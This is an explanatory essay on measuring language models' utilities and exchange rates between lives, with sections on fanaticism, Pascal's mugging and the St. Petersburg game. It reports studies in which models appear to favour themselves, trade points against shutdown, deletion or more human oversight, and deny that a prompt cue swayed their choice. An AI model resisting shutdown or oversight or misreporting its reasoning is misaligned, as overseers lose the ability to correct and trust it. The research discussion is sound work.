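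The groups in these questions were small compared with a country's population. The paper describes its method using only symbols for the quantities (N₁, N₂ and so on), but critics have quoted questions from the experiment's code that involve between one and 600 people, and Mazeika has mentioned groups of at least a thousand. An exchange rate for a billion lives would therefore require extrapolating by a factor of about a million.

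Some of the published rates may also be extrapolations. The axis on the chart of individuals' wellbeing runs from 0.00001 to 1,000. At a rate of 0.00001, one year for the reference person would equal 100,000 years for someone else. Unless the questions offered quantities that large, the model would never have made a choice near the point of indifference, and such a rate would come from extending the curves.

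### How exchange rates change with quantity

When two goods' curves have different slopes, the exchange rate between them changes with quantity. To see how fast, set the utility of Nᵢ units of good i equal to the utility of Nⱼ units of good j:

aᵢ ln Nᵢ + bᵢ = aⱼ ln Nⱼ + bⱼ.

Solving for Nⱼ gives

Nⱼ = exp( (bᵢ − bⱼ) / aⱼ ) · Nᵢ^(aᵢ/aⱼ).

Dividing both sides by Nᵢ gives the number of units of j that equal each unit of i:

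Nⱼ / Nᵢ = exp( (bᵢ − bⱼ) / aⱼ ) · Nᵢ^(aᵢ/aⱼ − 1).

If the slopes are equal, the last exponent is zero and the rate is the same for every quantity. As the quantities grow, each unit of good i is worth more and more units of good j if i has the steeper slope, and fewer and fewer if j does.

In an example with invented numbers, the first good has a = 0.5 and b = 0, and the second has a = 0.4 and b = 0.5.

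| Units of the first good | Units of the second good equal to each one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.51 |
| 100 | 0.91 |
| 148 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 |
| One million | 9.1 |
| One billion | 51 |
| One trillion | 287 |

The first good becomes worth more per unit than the second at about 148 units, so a researcher who tested only up to 100 units would conclude that the second is worth more. At a trillion units, each unit of the first good is worth about 287 units of the second. If the researcher had tested up to a thousand units, the last three rows would all be extrapolations, and the trillion row would extend the curves to a billion times the largest quantity tested.

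The rate also changes when the slopes differ by less. With slopes of 0.41 and 0.40, it grows by about 19% between one unit and a thousand, and doubles between one unit and a trillion. The 19% change would be very hard to notice given the errors the researchers tolerated.

These calculations also assume that both curves stay logarithmic. If the value of the second good has a ceiling above the tested range, a large enough amount of the first good might be worth more than any amount of the second, and there would be no exchange rate at that scale.

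A single published exchange rate hides any change with scale, because it averages comparisons made at different quantities. Some rankings don't vary quantity at all, including a 2026 dashboard from the Center for AI Safety, where Mazeika worked. They can show that a model puts one entity above another, but not how many of the lower-ranked one would make up for the difference.

### What choices without risk can identify

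The good fit of these logarithmic curves does not show that GPT-4o valued each additional life less than the one before. Taken literally, such a curve would mean that going from one life saved to two adds as much value as going from half a billion to a billion.

When neither option involves risk, a choice shows only which outcome the model prefers. As Mazeika and colleagues note, such preferences determine utility only up to transformations that keep the outcomes in the same order. One such transformation replaces U with exp(U/a). Applied to the logarithmic curve, it gives

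exp(U/a) = exp(b/a) · N,

which is proportional to N. A judge with this value function would rank every quantity of the good exactly as a judge with the logarithmic function does. One of them thinks a million lives are a thousand times as valuable as a thousand lives, and the other thinks they are only modestly more valuable.

Two outcomes that have equal utility before the transformation still have equal utility after it, so an exchange rate can be meaningful even when the shape of the value function is unknown.

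Choices can also show that the exchange rate between two goods changes with quantity. In the invented example, replacing U with exp(U/0.5) makes the value of the first good N, which is proportional to number, and the value of the second 2.72 · N^0.8, which is not. No order-preserving transformation can make both values proportional to N, because the exchange rate would then be constant. So riskless choices can show that one good's value function is more curved than another's, but not how curved either of them is.

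The Thurstonian model uses both the order of the outcomes and how often the language model picks each one. If the language model picks 200 lives over 100 as reliably as 2,000 over 1,000, the fitted gaps in utility will be about equal, and the curve will look logarithmic. But these frequencies also depend on how precisely the language model handles large numbers.

Suppose a judge values lives in exact proportion to their number but estimates each total with an error whose standard deviation is half that total. It would choose two lives over one about 81% of the time, and two million over one million just as often, because the errors grow in proportion to the totals. A judge with a logarithmic value function and errors of constant size could give the same 81% in both cases. When one group is three times as large as the other, the proportional judge would choose it 90% of the time and the logarithmic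 judge 92%. Twenty answers per pair would be too few to distinguish those rates.

The Thurstonian model can describe either judge, because each outcome can have its own variance. Small differences in the percentages, or details of the fitting procedure, may determine which description fits better.

The logarithmic shape may therefore reflect how easily a model tells two numbers apart. Cacioli's finding that small models space numbers almost logarithmically in their internal representations makes this more plausible. But one of those models picked the larger of two numbers almost perfectly, and a capable model will probably always choose to save the larger group, so most of the information about slopes must come from comparisons between different goods. A model might answer those inconsistently because it is unsure how the goods compare, even if it easily tells the numbers apart.

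Gambles could distinguish between these explanations. A judge with a proportional value function would treat an even chance of saving either one person or 1,000 people as equal to saving about 500 people for certain, while a judge with a logarithmic one would treat it as equal to saving about 32. Mazeika and colleagues did test lotteries, but mainly to check whether a model's utility for a lottery matched the average utility of its outcomes.

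### Choosing who lives or comparing the news

Other objections are about what the models were choosing between. One critic pointed out that a willingness to trade ten American lives for one Japanese life could mean several things. GPT-4o might give military advice that sacrifices almost ten Americans to save one Japanese person. It might count a Japanese life ten times as heavily when it compares charities. Or, if it ran a company, it might accept ten times as many workplace deaths among American employees. Researchers could simulate each of these situations and change only the nationalities, but the paper did not. The critic thought its results were very weak evidence that GPT-4o would behave in any of these ways.

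Mazeika replied that the questions were about saving people from terminal illness, that other phrasings gave very similar results, and that the logarithmic curves fitted well. This reasonably defends the measurement, but the critic mostly doubted that the measurement predicts anything else. When another reader raised a similar doubt, Mazeika argued that preferences about hypothetical situations are still worth studying. If someone says they hate the people of another country, we worry even without evidence that they would hurt anyone.

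Mazeika and colleagues also checked whether the utilities they measured were stable. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, relabeled the options, and placed the questions after long passages about software. The utilities from these versions were strongly correlated. But a correlation across very different outcomes, such as receiving $10 and an asteroid hitting the Earth, can be high even if the small gaps between similar outcomes change. Exchange rates between lives in different countries depend on those small gaps.

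The critic who reran the experiments objected specifically to the prompt, which describes the options as "observations about the state of the world", so a model might compare two pieces of news instead of choosing who lives and who dies. In one trial, GPT-4o mini had a 68% chance of choosing $30 over saving one person from terminal illness. When the critic asked for an explanation, the model's response described the money as a direct benefit to itself and gave no indication that taking it meant the person would die.

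That example is weak by itself. With the options in the opposite order, the model almost always picked the life. When Mazeika tested the original order, the model picked the life more than 95% of the time. When the critic repeated the test, the results ranged from about 60% for the money in one run to about 90% for the life in another.

The critic's main experiment is much stronger. In the original prompts, one option might be that 600 Christians are saved and the other that 500 Muslims are saved. The critic rewrote the prompts so that each option described what happened to both groups. Either the 600 Christians lived and the 500 Muslims died, or the Muslims lived and the Christians died. With the rewritten prompts, GPT-4o mini chose a life over $30 in more than 99.9% of cases. The disparities between religions and between nationalities became much smaller in both GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini,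 but did not disappear.

Mazeika replied that the original questions deliberately asked the model to compare two states of the world with an assumed baseline, and that different wording can imply different states. Mazeika also argued that a question about people who would otherwise die already makes clear that choosing one group means losing the other. The critic doubted that the published comparison of countries had used that phrase. Even if it had, that would not explain why spelling out the consequences changed the results so much.

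A model that compares news might prefer one item for reasons other than how much it values the people involved. The critic gave the example of someone who recovers from malaria. In Nigeria this is simply good news, but in the United States it could also mean that malaria has started to spread there, so a model could prefer the Nigerian news without valuing American lives less. Mazeika answered that the actual questions were about terminal illnesses, which people get everywhere, so they carried no such implication. The critic thought a weaker form of the problem remained.

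Mazeika and colleagues concede part of this in the published paper. They write that their prompts do not set a shared baseline, so a model that believes cancer has already been cured might assign little utility to the observation that it has been cured. They say they found little distortion from this in practice.

The evidence that GPT-4o was selfish has a similar weakness. In a smaller test, the critic found that GPT-4o mini valued years of healthy life for "you" much more than for "you" followed by a note that this meant an AI assistant. It valued years for an AI assistant that the prompt did not call "you" even less. The model may not always have understood "you" to mean itself, and it is unclear what a year of healthy life would be for an AI system.

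Mazeika also reported that exchange rates moved much closer to one when models reasoned before answering. The 2025 figures describe only immediate one-letter answers, and a model that reasons first may treat lives much more equally.

### Exchange rates in different contexts

Models usually judge outcomes as part of some larger task. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) tested whether this matters by giving five models the same choices in five contexts. One was the bare question. In the others, the model was writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, and had to choose an option to complete it. The models could reason for up to 768 tokens (short pieces of text) before choosing.

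The choices covered 50 outcomes, including preventing one death in each of seven regions, gaining or owing up to $100 million, saving 100 animals of various kinds, and stopping an attempt to shut the model down. For each context, Trhlik and colleagues compared every pair 20 times and fitted a separate set of utilities.

The overall rankings were very similar across contexts, with an average rank correlation of 0.96, but the exchange rates were much less stable. The largest rate in any context was 2.47 times the smallest for the median pair of outcomes, and at least 22 times for one pair in ten.

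| Model | Largest rate divided by smallest, median pair |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.69 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.15 |
| Qwen3 30B | 2.33 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 2.49 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.68 |

Some rankings that matter for safety also changed with the context. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing a death in six of the seven regions. It did so in two regions when writing the video script, and in no regions in the other three contexts.

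Trhlik and colleagues set the utility of "no change" to zero and divided one outcome's utility by another's, whereas the 2025 paper looked for quantities with equal utility, so their rates measure different things. A 2.47-fold change in a ratio of utilities could correspond to a large or a small change in the number of lives. Suppose the second good has a slope of 0.5. If its utility stays at 1 and the first outcome's rises from 1 to 2.47, it takes about 19 times as much of the second good to match the first outcome. If its utility stays at 0.1 and the first outcome's rises from 0.1 to 0.247, it takes only about 1.3 times as much. Some of the most extreme changes may come from dividing by utilities close to zero.

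Random variation explains part of the result, since the largest of five noisy estimates will always be above the smallest. But context also had an effect. When Trhlik and colleagues compared each outcome's rank in each pair of contexts, 21.9% of the differences were statistically significant. In a related experiment, Llama 3.3 70B chose between countries on questions such as which has the more interesting culture. Changing the context made a significant difference in 37% of comparisons, compared with 10% for paraphrasing the question and 5% for changing the randomness of the model's answers.

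It is unknown whether context matters more when the numbers are large. If a context changed only b in the logarithmic curves, it would multiply an exchange rate by the same factor at every quantity, but if it changed one good's slope, it would have a much larger effect on a trillion lives than on ten. The experiment cannot distinguish these cases because each question about human lives involved a single death or a single year of life.

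Much smaller changes to a prompt can also affect choices about whom to save. In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) had models from five families choose which of two groups to save, each with one to ten people. The groups differed in one characteristic, such as age, wealth or nationality (American or Nigerian). Some prompts also included a short cue favoring one group, such as the user's preference or a supposed survey result.

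On average, a cue changed how often the models picked a group by 15 percentage points, while running the same prompt again changed it by about one point. Across this test and two existing benchmarks, the average shift was between 12 and 18 points. In the life-saving test, 17.7% of the statistically significant effects went in the opposite direction from the one intended. In a follow-up with a sample of those cases, the models identified the cue but denied that it had affected their choice 78% of the time.

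A shift of this size could noticeably change an exchange rate. Suppose a cue makes a model choose one of two equally large groups 65% of the time instead of 50%. If both outcomes have a variance of 0.25 and the slope is 0.5, the implied exchange rate rises from 1 to about 1.7. With a slope of 0.2, it rises to about 3.9. A model that responds weakly to numbers would therefore appear to change its values more, even if its choices changed by the same amount.

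Blandfort and colleagues found that reasoning weakened the effect of emotional appeals and of the user's stated preference on the models' choices, but greatly strengthened the effect of examples in which someone had chosen the smaller group.

### Incoherent trade-offs and decision errors

An exchange rate exists only if the model would switch from one option to the other at some quantity. In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) looked for such switches in a simple game. A model picked 1, 2 or 3 and received that many points. In most versions, picking 3 also had an unpleasant consequence for the model, such as deletion, shutdown, less computing power or more human oversight. In another version, picking 2 earned it free time. The prompt rated the severity of the consequence, or the amount of free time, from 0 to 10, and the researchers asked each question 50 times at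 every level.

Mikaelson and colleagues tested eight models with six kinds of consequence, making 48 combinations. In 23 of them, the model's choices changed significantly as the rating rose. Only 15 had a switching point between 0 and 10. After also considering the size and pattern of the changes, they counted four or five combinations as coherent (their paper gives both 8.3% and 10.4%). They found no trade-off in 26 combinations.

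These results are compatible with the finding that a utility function predicts most of a model's choices, because a model can rank very different outcomes consistently even if its choices do not depend on how severe one particular consequence is. The game's instructions were also to maximize points, so a model that always picked 3 may just have been following them. And a rating of 7 out of 10 for shutdown is much vaguer than a number of lives. Still, if a model's choices do not change with the amount at stake, fitting a curve to them can produce an exchange rate that its choices would not follow.

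A model can also make choices that do not serve its preferences. It might plan badly, repeat an earlier answer out of habit, or make an occasional mistake. A researcher who assumes every choice reflects the model's values will mistake some of these errors for values.

In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) tried to estimate preferences and errors at the same time. Their statistical model has two parts. One is a utility function with weights for the player's own payoff, other players' payoffs, inequality and the environment. The other describes how the player makes decisions, including how far ahead it plans, how reliably it picks the action it values most, and how strongly it tends to repeat itself.

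Researchers gave language models 24 personas, each with its own priorities, and had them play three games in which individual and group interests conflict. The language models also took 15 standard tests of social preferences. Preferences estimated from the tests did not consistently predict how the language models played the games. A statistical model fitted to one game did help predict choices in the others, and allowing for errors improved predictions of held-out choices.

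The findings of Abels and colleagues support both sides of the dispute about exchange rates. The models seem to have had preferences that carried over from one game to another, but standard questions did not measure them reliably. The study covered payoffs and environmental outcomes, so the same may not be true of choices about lives.

Researchers could investigate the logarithmic curves in a similar way. They could fit two statistical models, one in which the judge values each additional life less than the last, and one in which it values every life equally but handles large numbers imprecisely. Both might fit choices between groups of up to a thousand people, so the researchers could then check which better predicts the judge's choices in gambles and in trades involving millions or billions of lives.

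## Tiny probabilities of enormous outcomes

To find an option's expected value, we multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results:

EV = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ.

Expected value theory ranks options by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. If a judge values lives in proportion to their number, a one-in-a-billion chance of saving a trillion people is exactly as good as saving a thousand people for certain. With two trillion people at stake, the judge should, under this theory, take the chance and let the thousand die, although the gamble will almost certainly save nobody.

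Fanaticism is the view that a tiny chance of a large enough good is better than the certainty of a modest one. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* defines it more exactly as the claim that, for any probability p above zero and any finite value v, there is a finite value V so large that a chance p of V is better than v for certain. If value has no upper limit, expected value theory implies fanaticism, because V can always be greater than v/p.

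### Pascal's mugging

Eliezer Yudkowsky described the best-known example in a 2007 blog post, *Pascal's Mugging*. A stranger asks for five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. That is vastly more than the 3^^^3 people who get dust specks in their eyes in Yudkowsky's other puzzle. The stranger is almost certainly lying. But even if the chance that the threat is real is only 1 in 10^100, the expected number of deaths is still too large to write out, so a judge who weighs the threat in proportion to expected deaths should pay.

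Larger threats are less believable, but perhaps not by enough to offset the larger number of victims. A common way of assigning probabilities gives higher probabilities to hypotheses with shorter descriptions. In one version, each additional bit in the shortest program for a hypothesis halves its initial probability, however much time or memory the program would need. Going from 3^^^3 to 3^^^^3 victims takes only one more arrow. If that adds ten bits, the probability falls by a factor of 1,024, while the number of victims grows by a factor too large to write out in digits.

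The stranger might also kill the people even after being paid, or kill them only because of the payment. Considering these possibilities resolves the problem only if the probabilities cancel exactly, since any remaining difference is multiplied by 3^^^^3.

In 2009 the philosopher Nick Bostrom retold the story as a dialogue in which an unarmed mugger promises Pascal an enormous reward in exchange for his wallet. Once Pascal says how unlikely the mugger is to keep the promise, the mugger can make up for this by naming a large enough reward. Pascal's original wager was about an infinite reward in heaven. The mugging involves only finite quantities, so it does not depend on the paradoxes of infinity, according to the EA Forum's page on the subject.

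### The St. Petersburg game

The St. Petersburg game, a much older puzzle, has the same structure. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If the first heads comes on toss n, the player wins 2^n dollars. The chance of this is 1/2^n, so each possible toss adds one dollar to the expected value, and the total is infinite. Yet half of all games pay only $2, and few people would pay much to play.

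The mathematician Daniel Bernoulli answered in the eighteenth century that each additional dollar matters less to someone who already has many. If the value of a prize is the logarithm of its dollar amount, and we ignore the player's other wealth, the game is worth 2 ln 2, the same as a guaranteed $4.

A logarithmic judge is very cautious about lives. Such a judge would be indifferent between saving a million people for certain and an even chance of saving a trillion, with one person saved otherwise:

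½ ln(10^12) + ½ ln(1) = ln(10^6).

To a proportional judge, the same gamble would be as good as saving 500 billion people for certain. It matters that the gamble saves one person if it fails, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a strictly logarithmic judge would refuse any gamble that might save nobody. Using ln(1 + N) avoids this problem and hardly changes the values for large numbers.

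However, a logarithm has no ceiling, so faster-growing prizes bring the problem back. Suppose the prize for a first heads on toss n is 2^(2^n). The first six prizes are 4, 16, 256, 65,536, about 4.3 billion and about 1.8 × 10^19. With each toss, the logarithm of the prize doubles and the chance of winning it halves, so each toss adds the same amount, ln 2, to the expected value, which is infinite again. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) traces this kind of observation back to at least 1934.

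### A chain of good trades

Beckstead and Thomas also show that the problem does not depend on expected value theory. They imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%, then for one that gives a hundred years with a slightly lower probability, and so on. After 50,000 exchanges, the person has less than one chance in 10^21 of living for 10^50,000 years.

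The exact numbers are unimportant. In a shorter chain, each trade cuts the probability by 1% of its current level and multiplies the payoff by ten:

| Trades accepted | Chance of the payoff | Years of happy life |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 |
| 1 | 99% | 10 |
| 10 | 90% | 10^10 |
| 100 | 37% | 10^100 |
| 500 | 0.7% | 10^500 |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 10^1,000 |

Each trade looks excellent, but together they exchange a guaranteed year of life for about one chance in 23,000. Anyone offered these trades must accept that the last ticket is better than the first, refuse some trade along the way, or deny that "better than" is transitive. Beckstead and Thomas call accepting the last ticket recklessness, which is nearly the same as fanaticism, and refusing a trade timidity. They mostly set aside denying transitivity.

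The chain resembles the one from torture to dust specks, but it varies probability instead of the intensity of pain. There is no boundary between high and low probabilities comparable to the point where pain becomes unbearable.

A judge who maximizes expected value stops at a different point depending on the value function:

| Value function | Trades accepted |
|---|---|
| Proportional | All 1,000 |
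| Power, ρ = 0.2 | All 1,000 |
| Power, ρ = 0.03 | All 1,000 |
| Logarithmic | About 100 |
| Bounded, reaching half its ceiling at one million years | 8 |

For a power function with exponent ρ, a trade is an improvement whenever 0.99 × 10^ρ is greater than 1, which is true for any ρ above about 0.0044. A judge with an exponent of 0.03, as in gpt-4o-mini's ratings of small wins, would take every trade. Even very weak sensitivity to scope therefore does not prevent fanaticism if the prizes grow quickly enough. The logarithmic judge stops because each trade adds a fixed amount of value while reducing the chance of getting any. It would never stop if each trade squared the payoff instead, starting from ten years.

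The payoffs in this chain soon become too large to be physically possible. If they were numbers of people, twelve trades would reach a trillion with the chance still at 89%, and about 80 would reach the number of atoms in the observable universe. Someone could therefore take every physically possible tenfold trade without ever facing a tiny probability.

Refusing a trade has its own difficulties. Beckstead and Thomas describe a raffle that gives a 10% chance of saving 1,000 people. Suppose we change it so that the winning ticket saves 10,000 people 99% of the time, but the mechanism fails the other 1% of the time and saves only 999. This seems clearly better. A second change raises the 10,000 to 100,000 and lowers the 999 to 998. After a thousand such changes, a failure saves nobody, and the raffle gives a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1,003 people. Each change saves ten times as many people when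 the mechanism works and one fewer when it fails. Someone who thinks the final raffle is no better than the original must object to at least one of these changes.

### Wilkinson's defence of fanaticism

Wilkinson begins with a donor who has $2,000 to give to one of two charities. The first would certainly use it to prevent a death from malaria. The second researches computers made of positronium, an exotic form of matter, and this research has a minute chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible in the distant future. Expected value theory favors the research even if the chance is 1 in 10^100. Wilkinson agrees that this is counterintuitive but argues that every alternative is worse.

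Part of the defence of fanaticism is that people have poor intuitions about small probabilities. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as with a rate of 1 in a million. In another, many people thought an operation with a 1% risk of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk. These findings weaken the intuition against fanaticism, but, as with the dust specks, we should also distrust the intuition that every trade in the chain is good.

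Wilkinson next argues from scale independence, the principle that multiplying every value in two gambles by the same number should not change which is better. Someone who treats lives as equally valuable but makes decisions with a bounded function violates this principle. When applied to lives, the bounded function from the chain ranks a 90% chance of saving 2,000 people above saving 1,000 for certain, but ranks a 90% chance of saving two billion below saving one billion for certain.

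We can reject fanaticism and keep scale independence, but only by being extremely sensitive to small differences in probability. For some pairs of probabilities, as close together as we like, we must then hold that no prize at the lower probability is better than even a trivial prize at the higher one.

A further argument is that, under a bounded function, the right choice could depend on events nobody can change, such as how many people lived well in ancient Egypt. Suppose a judge with the same bounded function must choose between saving a billion people for certain and a 90% chance of saving two billion. If no other lives count, the judge prefers the certain billion. If a trillion good lives already exist elsewhere, the judge prefers the gamble, because against such a large background population the function rises almost in proportion to the number of lives saved. Wilkinson argues that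 everyone who rejects fanaticism faces some version of this problem. *Against Anti-Fanaticism* (Tarsney, 2023) also concludes that the intuitions against fanaticism are untenable.

Wilkinson assumes that moral value is the sum of the value in all lives and has no upper limit. The arguments are therefore strongest against people who agree that a trillion lives are a thousand times as valuable as a billion but still refuse to gamble accordingly. Someone who thinks total value approaches a ceiling as lives are added can reject that assumption.

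Fanaticism also has strange consequences. Imagine two St. Petersburg games with prizes in units of value. A fanatic would trade the winnings from the first game, however large, for a ticket to the second, even though the games were equally good before anyone tossed a coin. Beckstead and Thomas also argue that a fanatic must prefer any chance of an infinite payoff to every finite one, so only proof that the infinite payoff is impossible could change the fanatic's mind. They add that if we weigh moral theories by how likely they are to be true and maximize the expected result, even slight confidence in a fanatical theory makes our decisions fanatical.

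### Ways to avoid fanaticism

A bounded value function rules out fanaticism, but it protects against a mugger only if the ceiling is low enough. If saving N lives has value VN/(N + K), where V is the ceiling and K is the number of lives at which value reaches half the ceiling, then a small chance p of saving an unlimited number of people is worth about as much as saving pK people for certain. A one-in-a-billion chance is therefore worth a thousandth of a life if K is one million, and a million lives if K is one quadrillion.

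A low ceiling also leads to odd choices when the probabilities are ordinary. Beckstead and Thomas compare two gambles on a coin toss. One gives ten billion years of happy life on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The other gives 10^80 years of happy life on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. If ten billion years is close enough to the ceiling, the extra second of misery outweighs all the additional happy years.

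Bounds on harm are even harder to accept, because they encourage gambling with disasters. If the badness of deaths follows the same bounded function, with K at one million, the first billion deaths account for almost all the badness possible, so a 99.8% chance of a trillion deaths is less bad than a billion deaths for certain.

Bounded views can even favor some options that are very unlikely to succeed. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians cannot rule out that the past was terrible. If history was as good as it seems, total value is already near its upper bound, and helping everyone alive adds almost no value. A bounded view might therefore prefer an option that helps only a few people, and only if the past was terrible.

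Other philosophers, including Nick Smith and Bradley Monton, would ignore sufficiently small probabilities. The simplest version of this rule fails when we describe outcomes in enough detail, because an even chance of ten happy years covers countless slightly different lives, each of which may be improbable enough to ignore. Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule by ignoring the best and worst tails of the distribution, except to break ties. Under the repaired rule, 10^80 good lives with a probability just below the threshold are still no better than one good life with a probability just above it, and a large risk can be split into many small ones so that the rule ignores each one.

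Smith argues that real decision-makers cannot calculate with perfect precision, so a rule that lets them ignore outcomes with zero probability must also let them ignore outcomes with a probability below some small ε. Wilkinson replies that the new rule would need a margin of error too, which would let them ignore outcomes with a probability below 2ε, then 3ε, and eventually outcomes of any probability.

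Monton argues that we live only once. Maximizing expected value works well over enough repetitions, but nobody lives long enough to win a one-in-a-billion gamble by repeating it. Wilkinson finds this argument more convincing for personal choices than for moral ones, since how well the world goes depends on the decisions of a huge number of people. Wilkinson's point also seems to apply to a widely used language model. If a million users follow its advice and each take an independent one-in-a-million gamble, there is about a 63% chance that at least one of them wins.

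A different response is to become more skeptical as the claimed payoff grows. The encyclopedia entry *Pascal's mugging* quotes a comment on Yudkowsky's post in which the economist Robin Hanson proposed a version of this. Hanson suggested that what a random person claims to be able to do has little connection with whether huge numbers of people get hurt. One precise form of the argument is that very few people can each control the fate of N others, so the probability of meeting such a person should fall at least as fast as 1/N. If the probability is c/N, the expected number of deaths is c for a threat of any size, and the mugger gains nothing by naming a larger number. If it falls only as fast as 1/√N, larger threats still raise the expected number of deaths.

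This is probably the most sensible reply to an actual mugger, but taken literally it could make a judge impossible to convince. Someone who starts with a probability of 1 in 3^^^^3 could see overwhelming evidence of the stranger's powers and still find hallucination more likely. The reply also doesn't help with the devil's trades, or with any prompt that states the probability, because it concerns what to believe rather than how to value a given chance.

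### Twenty-eight models play the St. Petersburg game

In *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (June 2026), Huang, Chen and colleagues described the St. Petersburg game to 28 models and asked each to give, as a single number, the most it would pay to play. They turned off extended reasoning for most models, repeated each question 10 times at a temperature of zero and 30 times at 0.7, and took each model's median bid.

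Most models gave low bids, as people do. At a temperature of zero, 25 of the 28 models gave a finite bid, and the median was $20. At a temperature of 0.7, 26 models did, and the median was $10. The expected value is infinite, but when the researchers told the models to calculate it first, 23 still gave finite bids.

Huang and colleagues then changed the game or the player's circumstances:

| Change | What the count measures | Models at temperature 0 | Models at temperature 0.7 |
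|---|---|---|---|
| At most 20 tosses | Bid the expected value, $21 | 25 | 26 |
| 100 games and $10,000 to spend | Bid the maximum, $100 a game | 15 | 13 |
| Player has $100 or $10,000 | Bid all the money | 13 | 13 |
| Player has a low-, middle- or high-income job | Raised the bid at each step up in income | 4 | 6 |

The counts in the first three rows can also include infinite or impossible bids.

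The original game always pays at least as much as the 20-toss version, whose top prize is $1,048,576, so nobody should pay more for the 20-toss version. But at a temperature of 0.7, nearly all the models bid $21 for the 20-toss version, and about half bid $10 or less for the original. At least 11 models must therefore have bid more for the 20-toss version.

The models probably calculated the expected value when it gave a usable answer, and otherwise named the kind of modest sum that people usually offer. Neither a bounded value function nor a consistent dislike of long shots can explain their bids. More than half of the $21 comes from prizes of $2,048 or more, which together have a chance of only 1 in 1,024, and models that bid the full $21 gave that chance its full weight.

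Some of the other bids look unwise by ordinary standards. A player who pays $100 for each of 100 games will probably lose most of the $10,000, since the chance of winning at least one prize of $8,192 or more in those games is about 2%.

The instruction "Imagine you are a human" changed some of these patterns. Huang and colleagues made 112 classifications, one for each model's response to each of the four changes. At a temperature of zero, the instruction raised the number they considered human-like from 13 to 27. It left 73 of the 112 in the same non-human-like category and lowered only 32 of 140 bids.

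They also compared three Qwen models before and after instruction tuning, which is post-training that teaches a model to follow instructions. At a temperature of zero, tuning lowered 25 of 48 bids and raised the number of human-like patterns from 2 to 5 out of 42. At 0.7, the number of human-like patterns fell from 3 to 1. So tuning lowered bids more reliably than it made the models respond to changes in the game as people would. Human-like bids are not necessarily wise, and the standard for human-like responses came from earlier research because no people answered the same prompts.

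### How models weigh probabilities

Other experiments suggest that capable models handle ordinary gambles fairly coherently. Mazeika and colleagues compared models' utilities for lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, with the average utility of the possible outcomes. The two were closer in more capable models. The same trend held when models had to estimate the probabilities themselves, such as each candidate's chance of winning the 2028 US presidential election.

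This finding cannot show how models treat tiny chances. A one-in-a-billion chance of moving from the worst outcome (about −3 on the fitted scale) to the best (about 3) should change a lottery's utility by about six billionths, which is too small to detect with any realistic number of forced choices.

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tested whether models make the same decision when the same question is put in different forms. For example, acting when the probability is above 33% is equivalent to treating a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm, or to accepting a bet at 2:1 odds. The most capable models were largely consistent across these forms in decisions about kidney-disease screening, a social deduction game and predictions of social science experiments. Weaker models were much less consistent.

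A model can make coherent decisions based on inaccurate probabilities. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models $1 for each coding task they solved and charged them $1 for each failure. The models' decisions to accept or decline tasks roughly maximized expected utility given their own estimates of success, but those estimates were too high. When payoffs are enormous, this kind of error could determine the decision. If a model values a plan in proportion to its chance of success, estimating a one-in-a-billion chance as one in a million makes the plan look a thousand times better.

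Probability weighting is the tendency to give a chance more or less weight than its stated size warrants. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that people often give small chances too much weight, which helps explain why the same person might buy both lottery tickets and insurance. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, found a different pattern in five language models. The models bet on whether a coin was in a red or a blue box, when six to nine of the ten boxes were the same color. A statistical model fitted to their choices suggested that they treated high probabilities as higher than they were, and low ones as lower, more than people did.

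This may not be a mistake in judging probabilities. The language models almost always picked the more common color, which is the best choice at any of these odds, and that consistency may have shown up as distortion in the fit. Even so, underweighting small chances would not prevent fanaticism. If a proportional judge gives a chance p a weight of p², a one-in-a-billion chance counts as one in 10^18, and the judge would still take it over saving one person for certain if it could save more than 10^18 people. Beckstead and Thomas make the same point about theories of risk that adjust probabilities. Unless value is bounded, these theories avoid recklessness only if they give some small chances no real weight.

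The wording of a problem can affect a model's choice more than the numbers do. In *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, Payne (2025) gave five models choices between options with the same expected value. In a championship game scenario, the models took the riskiest option in 86% of cases when their team was behind and 1% when the score was tied. In a scenario about changing careers, they became more cautious when facing a loss. These effects disappeared when Payne gave two of the models purely mathematical versions of the problems. A model might therefore respond differently to a tiny chance of preventing a trillion deaths than to an equal chance of saving a trillion lives.

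### How small the chances were

The experiments on models cover a much narrower range than the philosophical puzzles:

| Study | Smallest chance of a prize | Largest prize |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, 20-toss game | 1 in 524,288 | $1,048,576 |
| Li and colleagues | 1 in 10 | Game points |
| Payne, championship game | 1 in 4 | Two points in a match |

The original St. Petersburg game has no smallest chance or largest prize, but a model can answer it without considering any particular unlikely outcome. Most other tests use gambles closer to everyday ones. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) includes a choice between a certain $5 and a 1-in-1,000 chance of $5,000. One series of lotteries in *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (2025) offers chances as low as 10% and prizes of up to $1,700.

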